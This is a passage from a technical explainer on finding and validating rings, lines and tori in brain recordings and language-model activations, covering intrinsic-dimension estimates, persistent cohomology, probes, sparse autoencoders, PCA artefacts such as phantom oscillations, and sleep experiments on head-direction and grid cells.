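Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = m log μ, so plotting the left side against log μ gives a straight line with slope m. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) sets out these steps and gives a shortcut. Setting F = 0.5 makes m equal to log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. A median of 2 means one dimension, 1.41 means two, and 1.035 means twenty. In twenty dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so small errors in the distances change the estimate a lot.

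Even for a ring, noise makes the estimate too high at small distances, where it scatters the points in every direction. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust and shows how the estimate changes with scale. An estimate that stays near 1 over a wide range of distances is better evidence of a curve than any single estimate.

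Estimates also differ because people measure different things. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that intrinsic dimension and the various kinds of rank quantify different properties and need not agree. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, suspect that unreliable estimators also contribute to conflicting reports of low- and high-dimensional brain activity.

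For language models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activation vectors have between 768 and 2,048 entries. In larger models, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds values far below the length of the vectors, with a peak in the middle layers. These estimates cover all the variation between texts, so a variable such as a heading or a count would add about one dimension and could not be identified from the total. The estimate becomes useful when an experimenter varies one quantity and holds the rest steady.

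### Drawing the shape

Isomap links each state to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two states along the shortest chain of links. It places the states in two or three dimensions so that straight-line distances match these path lengths as closely as possible. This flattens a curled sheet and opens out a bent ring. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* uses Isomap to plot the activity of head-direction cells as a ring and reads the heading as the angle around it, during both waking and REM sleep. A single false link between distant parts of the data can distort the result, because many shortest paths will then run through that link.

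UMAP starts from a similar network of links, adjusts their strengths to the local density of points, and looks for a layout that keeps strongly linked points together. Gardner and colleagues used UMAP to visualize their torus, but relied on another method for evidence because a UMAP picture is hard to quantify. A more basic problem is that methods like UMAP always return some smooth surface, even when the data did not come from one, as Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*.

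### A barcode for eight points

Persistent cohomology, the method Gardner and colleagues relied on, counts holes. An example small enough to check by hand uses eight noisy points from a circle of radius 1:

A (1.1, 0), B (0.7, 0.8), C (0, 0.9), D (−0.8, 0.6), E (−1, −0.1), F (−0.6, −0.8), G (0.1, −1.1), H (0.8, −0.6)

Imagine a ball around each point, with all the balls growing at the same rate. When two balls touch, join their centres with a line. When three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle. Let d be the distance at which points join, which is twice the radius of the balls.

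- Below d = 0.67 there are eight separate pieces.
- Between 0.67 and 0.86 neighbouring points join up, until all eight form a single open chain.
- At 0.89 A joins B and closes the chain. A hole appears in the middle.
- Between 1.40 and 1.51 each point joins the points two places away. The new triangles cover the rim and leave the middle open.
- At 1.80 C joins F. Both had already joined H, so the triangle CFH fills in and covers the middle. The hole is gone.

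A barcode shows each feature as a bar that runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it vanishes. Here, eight bars represent separate pieces. Seven of them end by 0.86 and one never ends. Another bar, from 0.89 to 1.80, represents a loop. The points therefore form one piece with one loop, as a circle should.

Other shapes have other signatures:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed cavities |
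|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

On the torus, one loop runs around the ring and the other around the tube. The barcode in the first row is the same for a line, a solid disc and a single round cluster, so identifying a line attractor requires other evidence, such as an intrinsic dimension near 1 and an orderly progression of values from one end to the other.

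Barcodes are sensitive to stray points. If one extra point falls at the centre of the circle, triangles fill the hole by d = 1.10. The loop's bar shrinks from a length of 0.91 to 0.21, and a spurious second loop appears briefly, with a bar of length 0.10. This is one reason to thin the cloud before computing the barcode. Gardner and colleagues kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, then chose 1,200 of those from the densest neighbourhoods.

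Studies differ in how they decide which bars are long enough to count. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, sorted the bars by length and kept those above the largest gap. Gardner and colleagues instead shifted each neuron's activity in time by a random amount, which keeps each neuron's own rhythm but destroys the coordination between neurons. They repeated this 1,000 times and accepted only bars longer than any in the shuffled data. They call the rule a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established. The rule also excludes only uncoordinated activity, so a circle produced by a shared circular input would still pass.

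Failing to find a loop is also weak evidence that none exists. In Kang and colleagues' simulations, about 20 idealised grid cells were enough to reveal a torus, but with realistic spiking noise it took about 80. The method failed whenever the grid's pattern was too large to fit inside the enclosure, because the animal then never visited the whole torus. Similarly, a set of prompts that mentions only January to June can show at most an arc of the loop.

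### From a loop to an angle

Persistent cohomology also gives each point a coordinate around a loop. For each loop, it assigns a number of turns to every link. For the eight points, it could assign one full turn to the link from A to B and none to the others, so that a trip around the ring adds up to one turn. A least-squares step then spreads this turn as evenly as possible over the links. When only neighbouring points are joined, each link gets an eighth of a turn, and the points receive the angles 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. These differ from the true angles by at most about 8°. The starting point and direction are arbitrary.

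A torus adds a further ambiguity, because the angles θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂ identify a point just as well as θ₁ and θ₂. *Toroidal Coordinates* (2022) illustrates this with simulated neurons that encode the three angles of a bat's head. Computing each coordinate separately often gave mixtures of the three angles, while computing them together always recovered the angles themselves. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) presents a newer method for finding a coordinate that is easy to interpret. The method recovered the cyclic order of seven head-direction cells from their activity alone.

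These methods don't require the experimenter to know the variable in advance, which helps in the search for internally maintained variables. Rybakken and colleagues decoded an angle from neurons without using any record of behaviour, then compared it with the heading tracked by a camera. The two agreed well most of the time, but in one recording the researchers found 90 episodes, lasting two seconds on average, in which the decoded angle explained the neurons' firing better than the tracked heading did. The brain's internal estimate of heading may have drifted in those episodes, the camera may have been wrong, or the neurons may follow something slightly different, such as gaze. When the researchers subtracted the firing explained by the decoded angle and ran the procedure again, they found no further loop, only a single dimension of activity related to running speed.

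### Probes for a known variable

If the variable is already known, a supervised probe is quicker. This is a regression that predicts the variable from the state. For an angle it predicts the cosine and sine, since the angle itself jumps from 360° to 0°. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used such a probe for the days of the week. With the days numbered from α = 0 to 6, it is the matrix P that minimises

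Σ ‖P x − (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)‖²

where x is the activation, reduced beforehand to its first five principal components.

Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting a linear probe matters because the seven average activations for the days of the week, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, will almost certainly be linearly independent. If they are, then for any ordering of the days, some matrix maps them exactly to the corners of a regular heptagon. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model represents the week as a ring. Testing on new prompts is only a weak check, because a probe fitted to the days in scrambled order would probably pass too. A stricter test leaves Thursday out of the fitting and checks whether the probe places it between Wednesday and Friday. With recordings over time, the held-out data should be whole runs, because neighbouring moments in the same run are nearly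 identical.

Supervised multidimensional scaling, the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, turns the choice of shape into a contest. The researcher writes down a distance function for each candidate. For dates scaled from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), the line uses the plain difference δ, and the circle uses the length of the chord between two points:

d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The two ends of the year are as far apart as possible on the line but coincide on the circle. For each candidate, the method finds the linear projection of the activations whose distances best match d. It then scores the projection on held-out data by its stress, the sum of squared distance errors divided by the sum of squared target distances.

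In language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, dates usually formed a circle and durations formed a line with logarithmic spacing. Stress was much higher when labels were randomly reassigned, so the method does not find a shape regardless of the data. But competing shapes often scored so closely that Tiblias and colleagues needed hundreds of resampled comparisons to choose the best one, and they acknowledge that a model may use several shapes at once. The method also can't find a shape that nobody has proposed. The logarithmic spacing may come from the data, since the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically.

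### Circles among a model's features

Engels and colleagues also looked for circles without specifying them in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but both would be active at almost every point on it. Training penalises active features, so an autoencoder does better with many similar directions spread around the circle, only a few of which are active at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results.

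Two tests help distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of simpler ones. The first checks whether some rotation makes the two coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude are if neither helps to predict the other. The second checks whether a narrow band through the cloud of points contains a large share of them, which suggests that one coordinate is often inactive. A circle meets neither condition, so it counts as a two-dimensional feature. Among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two tests, and plots showed the days and months in calendar order around a circle.

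GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as expected from guessing. The larger Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each solved about 30, and interventions showed that the circle affected their answers.

### Do sparse autoencoders capture manifolds?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this approach works in general. They define an autoencoder as capturing a manifold if a small, fixed group of its features can reconstruct every point on it. An autoencoder may instead shatter the manifold, using a different feature for each region. They call the intermediate case dilution, in which many overlapping features are active and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

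The first test used artificial data that mixed several shapes into each data point, drawn from 48 known shapes including circles, tori, spheres and Möbius strips. Autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at a time. Using fewer features broke the shapes into fragments, while using more diluted them.

Researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For each known manifold, they added the most helpful features one at a time and measured how much of the variation the group explained. The explained variation levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The autoencoders preserve the geometry, but they mostly scatter it over many partly redundant features. Each feature responds to a limited stretch of the manifold, much as a head-direction cell responds to a limited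 range of headings. On the manifold of years, some features responded to the last digit, so they switched on once every ten years. Someone who inspected a single feature would be unlikely to recognise the manifold.

To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

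p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature is active overall, so Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. The link is positive when the features jointly span a manifold and negative when each covers a different part of it, because one is then active where the other is inactive. Strong links of either sign therefore indicate features that belong to the same group.

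In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them clearly. The test used only three features from each manifold, and the older method did find the weekday circle, though it probably misses a lot. Bhalla and colleagues also recovered a previously unknown manifold for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they regard such regrouping as an unreliable workaround until someone designs autoencoders that look for curves directly.

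### Gaps in the ring, and rough ground

In plots by Engels and colleagues, the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon, which left open whether activations could also fall between them. They tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday". The activations moved slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous circle.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with controls and came to doubt it. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far. When they pushed the state along the ring, the model's predicted hour hardly changed.

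The weekday ring, the best-known ring in language models, seems to consist of seven separate clusters with no continuous curve between them. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were so widely scattered that they appeared to fill the gaps. Gupta and colleagues took each excerpt, replaced its final weekday with each of the other six, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and the seven clusters became distinct. The preceding words had shifted all seven days together, without rotating them around the ring. Colours or temperatures may behave differently, because weekdays are an unusually discrete concept.

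Robinson and colleagues tested for smoothness on a larger scale, using token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Near a point on a smooth m-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside by about 2ᵐ, so a plot of log count against log radius has slope m. If the slope changes abruptly, the surface is irregular at that token or very sharply curved. In four models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, between 33 and 68 tokens failed this test. That is a small share of vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, but one true irregularity is enough to rule out a single smooth manifold. Passing the test does not show that the neighbourhood is smooth. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. In GPT-2, a quarter of the small-radius estimates were 20 or lower and a quarter were 531 or higher.

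These results concern the model's vocabulary, not the activations it computes while processing text, and a single variable could still have its own smooth curve. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) responds to them by assuming only that small neighbourhoods lie near a smooth manifold, or near a few of them. This assumption is also safer when searching for internal variables. A global map of all activations, such as a UMAP plot of a whole vocabulary, is a poor way to find a variable such as heading.

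### A shape can exist without any memory

Even a perfect ring only shows how a network encodes a variable and doesn't show what maintains it. A circle can also appear in data that involves no network, and so no dynamics that could hold a value. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text and applied PCA to the entries for the twelve months. The months formed a circle because months that are close in the year tend to appear in the same passages.

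The same goes for the weekday circle in a language model. The activation at the token "Tuesday" lies at Tuesday's place on the circle because the word is in the input. The activation at the next token may be off the circle, and a plot made from one token per prompt would look the same either way.

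## Artefacts that look like ramps, cycles and rings

Unlike the weekday plots, recordings of a network over successive steps have a time axis, but they are also easy to misread. After PCA, gradually changing activity tends to look like a ramp or an oscillation, even if no low-dimensional variable is involved.

### The principal components of a random walk

A random walk is the simplest case. Each state is the previous state plus a random step ξ:

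x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk that has many more dimensions than steps. Component k explains a fraction

ρ_k = 6/(π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. After t of the n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

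cos(πkt/n)

Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched both formulas closely.

Scaled to run from 1 at the start to −1 at the end, the first component of that walk is 0.71 at step 250 and 0 at step 500, and looks like a ramp when plotted. The second component falls from 1 to −1 by step 500 and then climbs back to 1, like one cycle of an oscillation. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that passes through the same point at about steps 167 and 833 and traces a closed loop in between. In the full space, those two states are about 26 step lengths apart.

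These waves come from the geometry of the walk. In so many dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so two states m steps apart are separated by about √m step lengths, wherever in the walk they occur. Apart from its two ends, the walk therefore has the same statistics at every moment, and the principal components of such data are waves. Park (2024) derives a similar result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid, in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. The slowest waves have the most variance because steps accumulate over long stretches.

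A random walk has memory, since every past step remains in the sum, but that memory is spread equally across all 10,000 dimensions, and nothing pulls the state back towards a line or a ring. With a leak, where each update multiplies the state by 1 − α before adding the step, the state still spreads like a random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 steps for a multiplier of 0.99. A recording much shorter than that would show nearly the same cosines as one without a leak.

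PCA finds the same smooth curves in every new walk, so repeating the experiment does not rule out an artefact. But the curves lie along different directions each time, so they disappear if the researcher projects a second walk onto the directions found in the first.

### Running sums inside networks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of training, where each state is the list of a network's weights. When they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, its path looked almost identical to a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along the first component, as in a walk with a steady drift.

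A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, because every layer adds its output to it. A random walk produces both a pattern that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers. *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, describes plots of activations by layer in which people had interpreted these patterns as two processes. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports curved paths through the layers after compressing the residual stream to two dimensions. Those curves may well reflect real computation, but their smoothness is not evidence of it.

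A better approach is to compare the data with a random walk built to match it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies token compression in language models, builds the walk by keeping the lengths of the observed steps, shuffling their order and pointing each in a random direction. It then counts how many components are needed to explain 99% of the variance. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed 0.82 to 0.89 times as many components as the random ones, so most of their apparent simplicity was also present in the random walks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the real path needed 83 components out of a possible 4,096, which was more than the matched random walk needed.

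Such curves can also be meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers at successive stages of training. The second component turned around partway through, as it would in a random walk. But the turn coincided with the lowest error on a separate set of unfamiliar problems, and its timing varied between differently trained models. The paper treats the turning point as meaningful only because of that independent measurement.

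### Phantom oscillations

Max Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that the problem extends well beyond random walks. Smooth data, or data containing copies of one signal shifted in time or space, can have oscillating principal components even when the data do not oscillate. Shinn's published code for the figures (2024) uses brain scans, recordings from monkeys, and simulated noise in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that researchers had long known of a spatial version of this effect, in which the principal components of ordinary photographs are waves.

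Shifts in time are easy to work through. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all produce the same brief response z(t), each with its own strength a and a small shift τ. To a first approximation, neuron i then has the activity

y_i(t) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts, one component would describe everything. With them, a second component appears that resembles z′. Suppose z is the bell curve e^(−t²/2), for which z′ = −tz. The pair (z, z′) starts near (0, 0), passes through (0.61, 0.61) at t = −1, (1, 0) at t = 0 and (0.61, −0.61) at t = 1, and returns to (0, 0). A single bump of activity has become a closed loop. Shifts like these are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from different sessions. In a working-memory experiment, the second and third components of the decision signal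 looked very much like the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

Phantom oscillations follow a recognisable pattern in which each component has its own frequency and the lower-frequency components explain more variance (*From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024). That paper studies a network trained on nuclear physics, in which the leading components of the vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness could not produce this split, because consecutive numbers alternate between even and odd.

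Cross-validation can miss this problem when PCA describes each trial as a mixture of waveforms, because two halves of the data are equally smooth and will yield the same waves. Goldring, De and colleagues (2026), in *Population-level temporal decoding and dynamical structure in frontostriatal circuits during decision making*, recorded from two brain regions while rats listened for a change in the rate of clicks. They could estimate the time since the sound began from activity on a trial left out of the fitting, with a typical error of 0.22 seconds within a one-second window. Always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.29 seconds, so the activity carries some information about elapsed time. They then applied PCA to the decoder's weights and found two patterns, a ramp and a transient bump. The held-out test covered the time estimates but not these patterns. Weights that merely vary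 smoothly with time would be expected to produce the same two shapes first, so the patterns are weaker evidence for two distinct kinds of dynamics.

### Rotations in motor cortex

The longest argument over such patterns concerns the motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues recorded neurons there while monkeys reached for targets, and reported in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012) that the state rotated in a consistent direction across different reaches. Their method, jPCA, reduces the activity to a few principal components and fits the rule

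dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M

The condition on M allows rotation but no growth or decay. In their interpretation, preparing a reach sets the starting state, and the cortex's own dynamics then generate the movement, much as a pendulum swings once released.

But rotation doesn't require neurons to influence one another. Suppose each neuron copies an outside signal, cos ωt, with its own delay φ:

r_i(t) = cos(ωt − φ_i) = cos φ_i cos ωt + sin φ_i sin ωt

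All the activity lies in one plane, and if the delays vary, the state rotates in that plane. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes how this objection developed. Michaels and colleagues found that jPCA also produced rotations in a model whose neurons only represented features of the movement, and that the original shuffling control could not distinguish these from rotations produced by neural dynamics. Lebedev and colleagues argued that the rotations reflected waves of activity travelling from one group of neurons to the next.

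Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a stricter control in 2017. Shuffling usually destroys so much structure that almost any real data set looks special in comparison. Their method instead generates artificial data, called surrogates, that keep the simpler features of the recording. It arranges the activity z in a block indexed by time, neuron and condition (here, the different reaches). As *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out, the covariance between two times s and t is

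Σ(s, t) = Σ_k Σ_c z(s, k, c) z(t, k, c)

where k runs over neurons and c over conditions, after subtraction of the averages. The method computes the covariance between neurons and between conditions in the same way. It then draws surrogates from the most random distribution that has, on average, the same means and the same three covariances. The surrogates are as smooth as the real data and their neurons are as strongly correlated, but they lack any further coordination between neurons, times and conditions. If jPCA fits the real data much better than it fits the surrogates, smoothness and correlation can't explain the rotation.

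Recordings from motor cortex passed this test. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* supports the dynamical view with a different kind of evidence. In idealised linear models, responses that reflect outside variables should be simplest across neurons, while responses that a population generates itself should be simplest across conditions. All the visual cortex recordings were simplest across neurons, and all the motor cortex recordings were simplest across conditions.

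This evidence counters the objection that any smooth data will rotate, but it doesn't show what causes the rotation. A travelling wave also coordinates activity across neurons and time, so it could pass the surrogate test. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* suggests that the rotation could also come from a circuit that keeps correcting the movement using signals from the body, in which case the loop that sustains it may run partly outside the cortex. Negative results can mislead too. In the same work, rotations that were significant in the full set of neurons were not significant in a smaller sample of them.

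### Sudden steps that average to a ramp

Averaging over trials can produce a ramp even without PCA. Suppose a neuron's activity jumps from 0 to 1 once per trial, at a random time. The average at time t is then the fraction of trials in which the jump has already happened. If the jumps are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the average rises in a straight line between those times, even though the activity in each trial is only ever 0 or 1.

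The difference between ramping and jumping matters because they need different kinds of memory. A network that ramps by adding up evidence needs something like a line attractor, while one that jumps needs only two stable states.

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys became the test case. Their average activity ramps up while a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, and most researchers took this as a sign that they accumulate evidence. Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that many of these neurons instead jump in a single step on individual trials. Replies disputed the statistics, and the question proved hard to settle from one neuron's spikes. According to *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, later work suggested that a different choice of sampling distribution could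 reverse the result, even on artificial data whose true form was known. In that study's own recordings of dopamine signals before a self-timed movement, a step fitted about half the trials best and a ramp fitted the other half best.

The dopamine study then used a more direct test, comparing when activity crossed different thresholds. A sudden step crosses every threshold at the same moment, while a ramp reaches higher ones later. This test and two other analyses favoured slow ramps.

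Recording many neurons at once is a more general solution, because activity can then be averaged over neurons within a single trial. This was difficult in LIP because neurons with the same preferred location are scattered, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes recordings from 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, along with neurons in the superior colliculus, which helps to trigger eye movements. The two areas had similar activity when averaged over trials but different dynamics on single trials.

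A ramp in a population average can still consist of steps if different neurons jump at different times. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* examines this possibility in a model. The ramp in this model is real in a useful sense, though, because the number of neurons that have switched on is a graded quantity within a single trial.

### Position in a transformer

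Transformers have another source of ramps and cycles, because their designers have to supply information about word order. The original 2017 design adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the vector for each token. With vectors of 512 entries, the periods range from about 6 tokens to about 60,000. Over a text of 500 tokens, the slowest sine rises in an almost straight line. A sine and cosine of the same shorter period trace a circle, and adding the slow sine as a third axis stretches the circle into a helix. All three shapes appear at the input for any text, including random words.

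GPT-2 instead learns a separate vector for each position, and these vectors also form a rough helix after training. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by angles proportional to position, at frequencies fixed in advance. The cache usually stores the keys after rotation, so any part of the key that was the same for every token before rotation moves around a circle as position increases.

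A model can also compute position without any such scheme. If an attention head gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and the text opens with a special marker, the marker's share of the mixture is 1 at the first token, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth. This gives later layers a smooth signal of position. Position is therefore a driven variable, even though it changes smoothly.

### Controls and the artefacts they remove

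- A time shuffle permutes the moments separately within each unit. It excludes patterns that would appear even if the values came in random order. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace* includes a control of this kind, repeated 1,000 times. On its own it is a weak test, because it also destroys smoothness. A long random walk passes easily, since its first component explains 61% of the variance before the shuffle and a tiny fraction afterwards.

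- A circular shift is a random time shift, like the one in the grid-cell study, that wraps the end of each unit's record around to the beginning. It removes chance resemblances between slow but unrelated signals. It works badly if the activity drifts throughout the recording. In a high-dimensional random walk, the shift replaces the first component with two waves that explain about 30% each, so the original 61% would wrongly look significant.

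- Surrogates that keep smoothness and covariance remove phantom oscillations and the rotations that smoothness alone produces. For a single time series, *Monte Carlo SSA* offers a similar test, which compares a suspected oscillation with noise that has a realistic mix of slow and fast fluctuations. Another option, which economists use for persistent data, is to apply PCA to the steps and not to the states. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, show how seriously persistence can distort the results otherwise.

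- Single-run analysis removes ramps that come from averaging steps. At the middle of the supposed ramp, the researcher checks whether individual runs have intermediate values or cluster at the two extremes.

- Removing position means subtracting the average activation at each token position over many unrelated texts. This takes out ramps and helices that every text shares, but it can also take out part of a real variable that tends to grow along the text, such as a count. A gentler check puts the same passage after openings of different lengths. A variable that depends on the passage will move with its words, while an effect of position will stay at the same token number.

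- An untrained network of the same design shows which patterns come from the architecture and the input alone. It catches fixed sines and running sums across layers. It would miss the helix in GPT-2, whose position vectors are random before training.

- Held-out prediction fits the directions on some runs and tests them on others. It removes curves that PCA has fitted to the accidents of a single run, including those of a random walk. It doesn't remove anything that all runs share, such as position, a common input or the same degree of smoothness. The held-out runs therefore need different inputs and different timing from those used in the fitting.

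## Experiments on brains: withdrawing input and perturbing activity

A ring or line that passes all these controls may still follow a signal from outside the network. Experiments on brains test for this by removing the outside signal or changing the activity directly.

### The head-direction ring in sleep

Head-direction cells stay coordinated during sleep, which suggests that they do more than relay signals from the eyes and balance organs. In *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) recorded these cells in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and in the postsubiculum, a cortical area that receives the thalamic signal. During sleep, the cells still formed a packet of activity about 60° wide. The packet drifted about as fast in REM sleep as in waking, and ten times faster in slow-wave sleep.

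Two teams later reanalysed these recordings, so their results are not independent evidence. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, found a ring in the neural activity during both waking and REM sleep. They used REM sleep alone to work out where on the ring each cell fires, and then decoded the heading of the awake mouse. Researchers usually do the reverse, training a decoder on waking activity and applying it to sleep, where there is no true heading to check the result against. The decoded heading closely followed the tracked heading once they had matched the ring's arbitrary starting point and direction. The order of the cells around the ring must therefore be present in sleep, without visual input.

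The other team overlaid the thalamic states from REM sleep on those from waking and found that the two rings almost coincided. In REM sleep the decoded heading spent about equal time at every angle, which argues against a ring with a few strongly attracting points. States on the ring moved in both directions with little average flow, while states off the ring tended to move back towards it. This looks like an attractor recovering after noise moves the state off the ring, but measurement noise can produce the same pattern. If random variation in a few cells' spikes makes a state appear off the ring, the next sample will probably lie closer, even if the underlying state never moved. Experimenters can avoid this problem by perturbing the state themselves.

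The REM recordings also show that a network's activity can stay on the ring of possible headings without holding a fixed position on it. In one mouse, the variance of the change in angle grew by about 1.1 square radians per second, so after one second the represented heading had typically moved about 60° (√1.1 ≈ 1.05 radians).

The drift was 20 to 50 times faster than in a matched model with independent noise in each neuron. Independent noise mostly pushes the state off the ring, and the network corrects those deviations. A noisy turning signal could explain the difference because it pushes the state along the ring. If such a signal still arrives during REM sleep, then sleep did not withdraw all the relevant input, and the drift rate is weak evidence of how long the network could hold a heading without input.

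In non-REM sleep, the states formed a cone instead of a ring. Position around the cone still corresponded to heading, while distance from its tip followed the overall level of firing, which rises and falls slowly in this stage. A barcode showed no lasting loop, even though the heading code was still present, because states near the tip filled the hole.

### The grid-cell torus in sleep

Heading is circular, so a network that copied it from its input would also have a ring of states. Grid cells are more informative because their states form a torus, which is not the shape of the floor a rat walks on.

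Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex of three rats. The rats foraged in a square enclosure, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box with high, opaque walls. The recorded cells included six modules, groups of grid cells whose firing patterns have the same spacing and orientation. The activity of each module formed a torus while the rats were awake. The regular firing patterns of individual cells became distorted on the wagon-wheel track, but the torus remained. It was also present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep.

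The cells' positions on the torus are stronger evidence than the number of tori. Each grid cell fires mainly at one position on the torus, specified by two angles. Between waking and sleep, that position shifted by about 30° on average, compared with 136° when Gardner and colleagues shuffled the cells' identities. The sleeping network therefore had the same torus as the waking one, with the cells in nearly the same arrangement.

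The failures may reflect which cells the probes sampled. One module showed no torus in either stage of sleep, but it contained only 72 usable cells. Another, with 111 cells, lost its torus only in slow-wave sleep. Gardner and colleagues sorted the second module's cells by their firing rhythm while the rat was awake, and the torus reappeared when they analyzed only the 69 cells that fired in bursts. Many grid cells outside this class also respond to head direction, which adds another dimension to the activity. The sorting did not use the torus, so it was not designed to produce one, but only one of the three classes showed a torus.

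### What a sleeping brain can still supply

The rest of the brain stays active in sleep, so an area that only copies a ring from another area can still pass this test. For example, *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that 87% of excitatory cells in the postsubiculum encoded heading, but they receive this signal from the thalamus, so their ring does not show that the postsubiculum maintains the heading.

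The thalamus may also be a relay. *Sharp waves of the head-direction system* (Viejo, 2024) describes the lateral mammillary nucleus, which receives a turning signal from the brainstem, as the likely site of the attractor. Viejo's earlier paper, *Thalamic head-direction cells are organized irrespective of their inputs* (2022), points to more local organisation, as its title suggests. A map of the connections would help, but according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (2024), nobody has yet been able to measure the connectivity between mammalian head-direction cells.

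Gardner and colleagues argue that hippocampal place cells, which fire at particular locations, are an unlikely source of the torus in grid cell activity. Some models build the grid pattern from place cells. But the correlations between place cells change across environments and between waking and sleep, so a torus built from them should change as well, and the observed torus did not. Gardner and colleagues accept that feedforward mechanisms may exist alongside the attractor. Their argument also does not rule out input from another, unrecorded network with a stable torus of its own.

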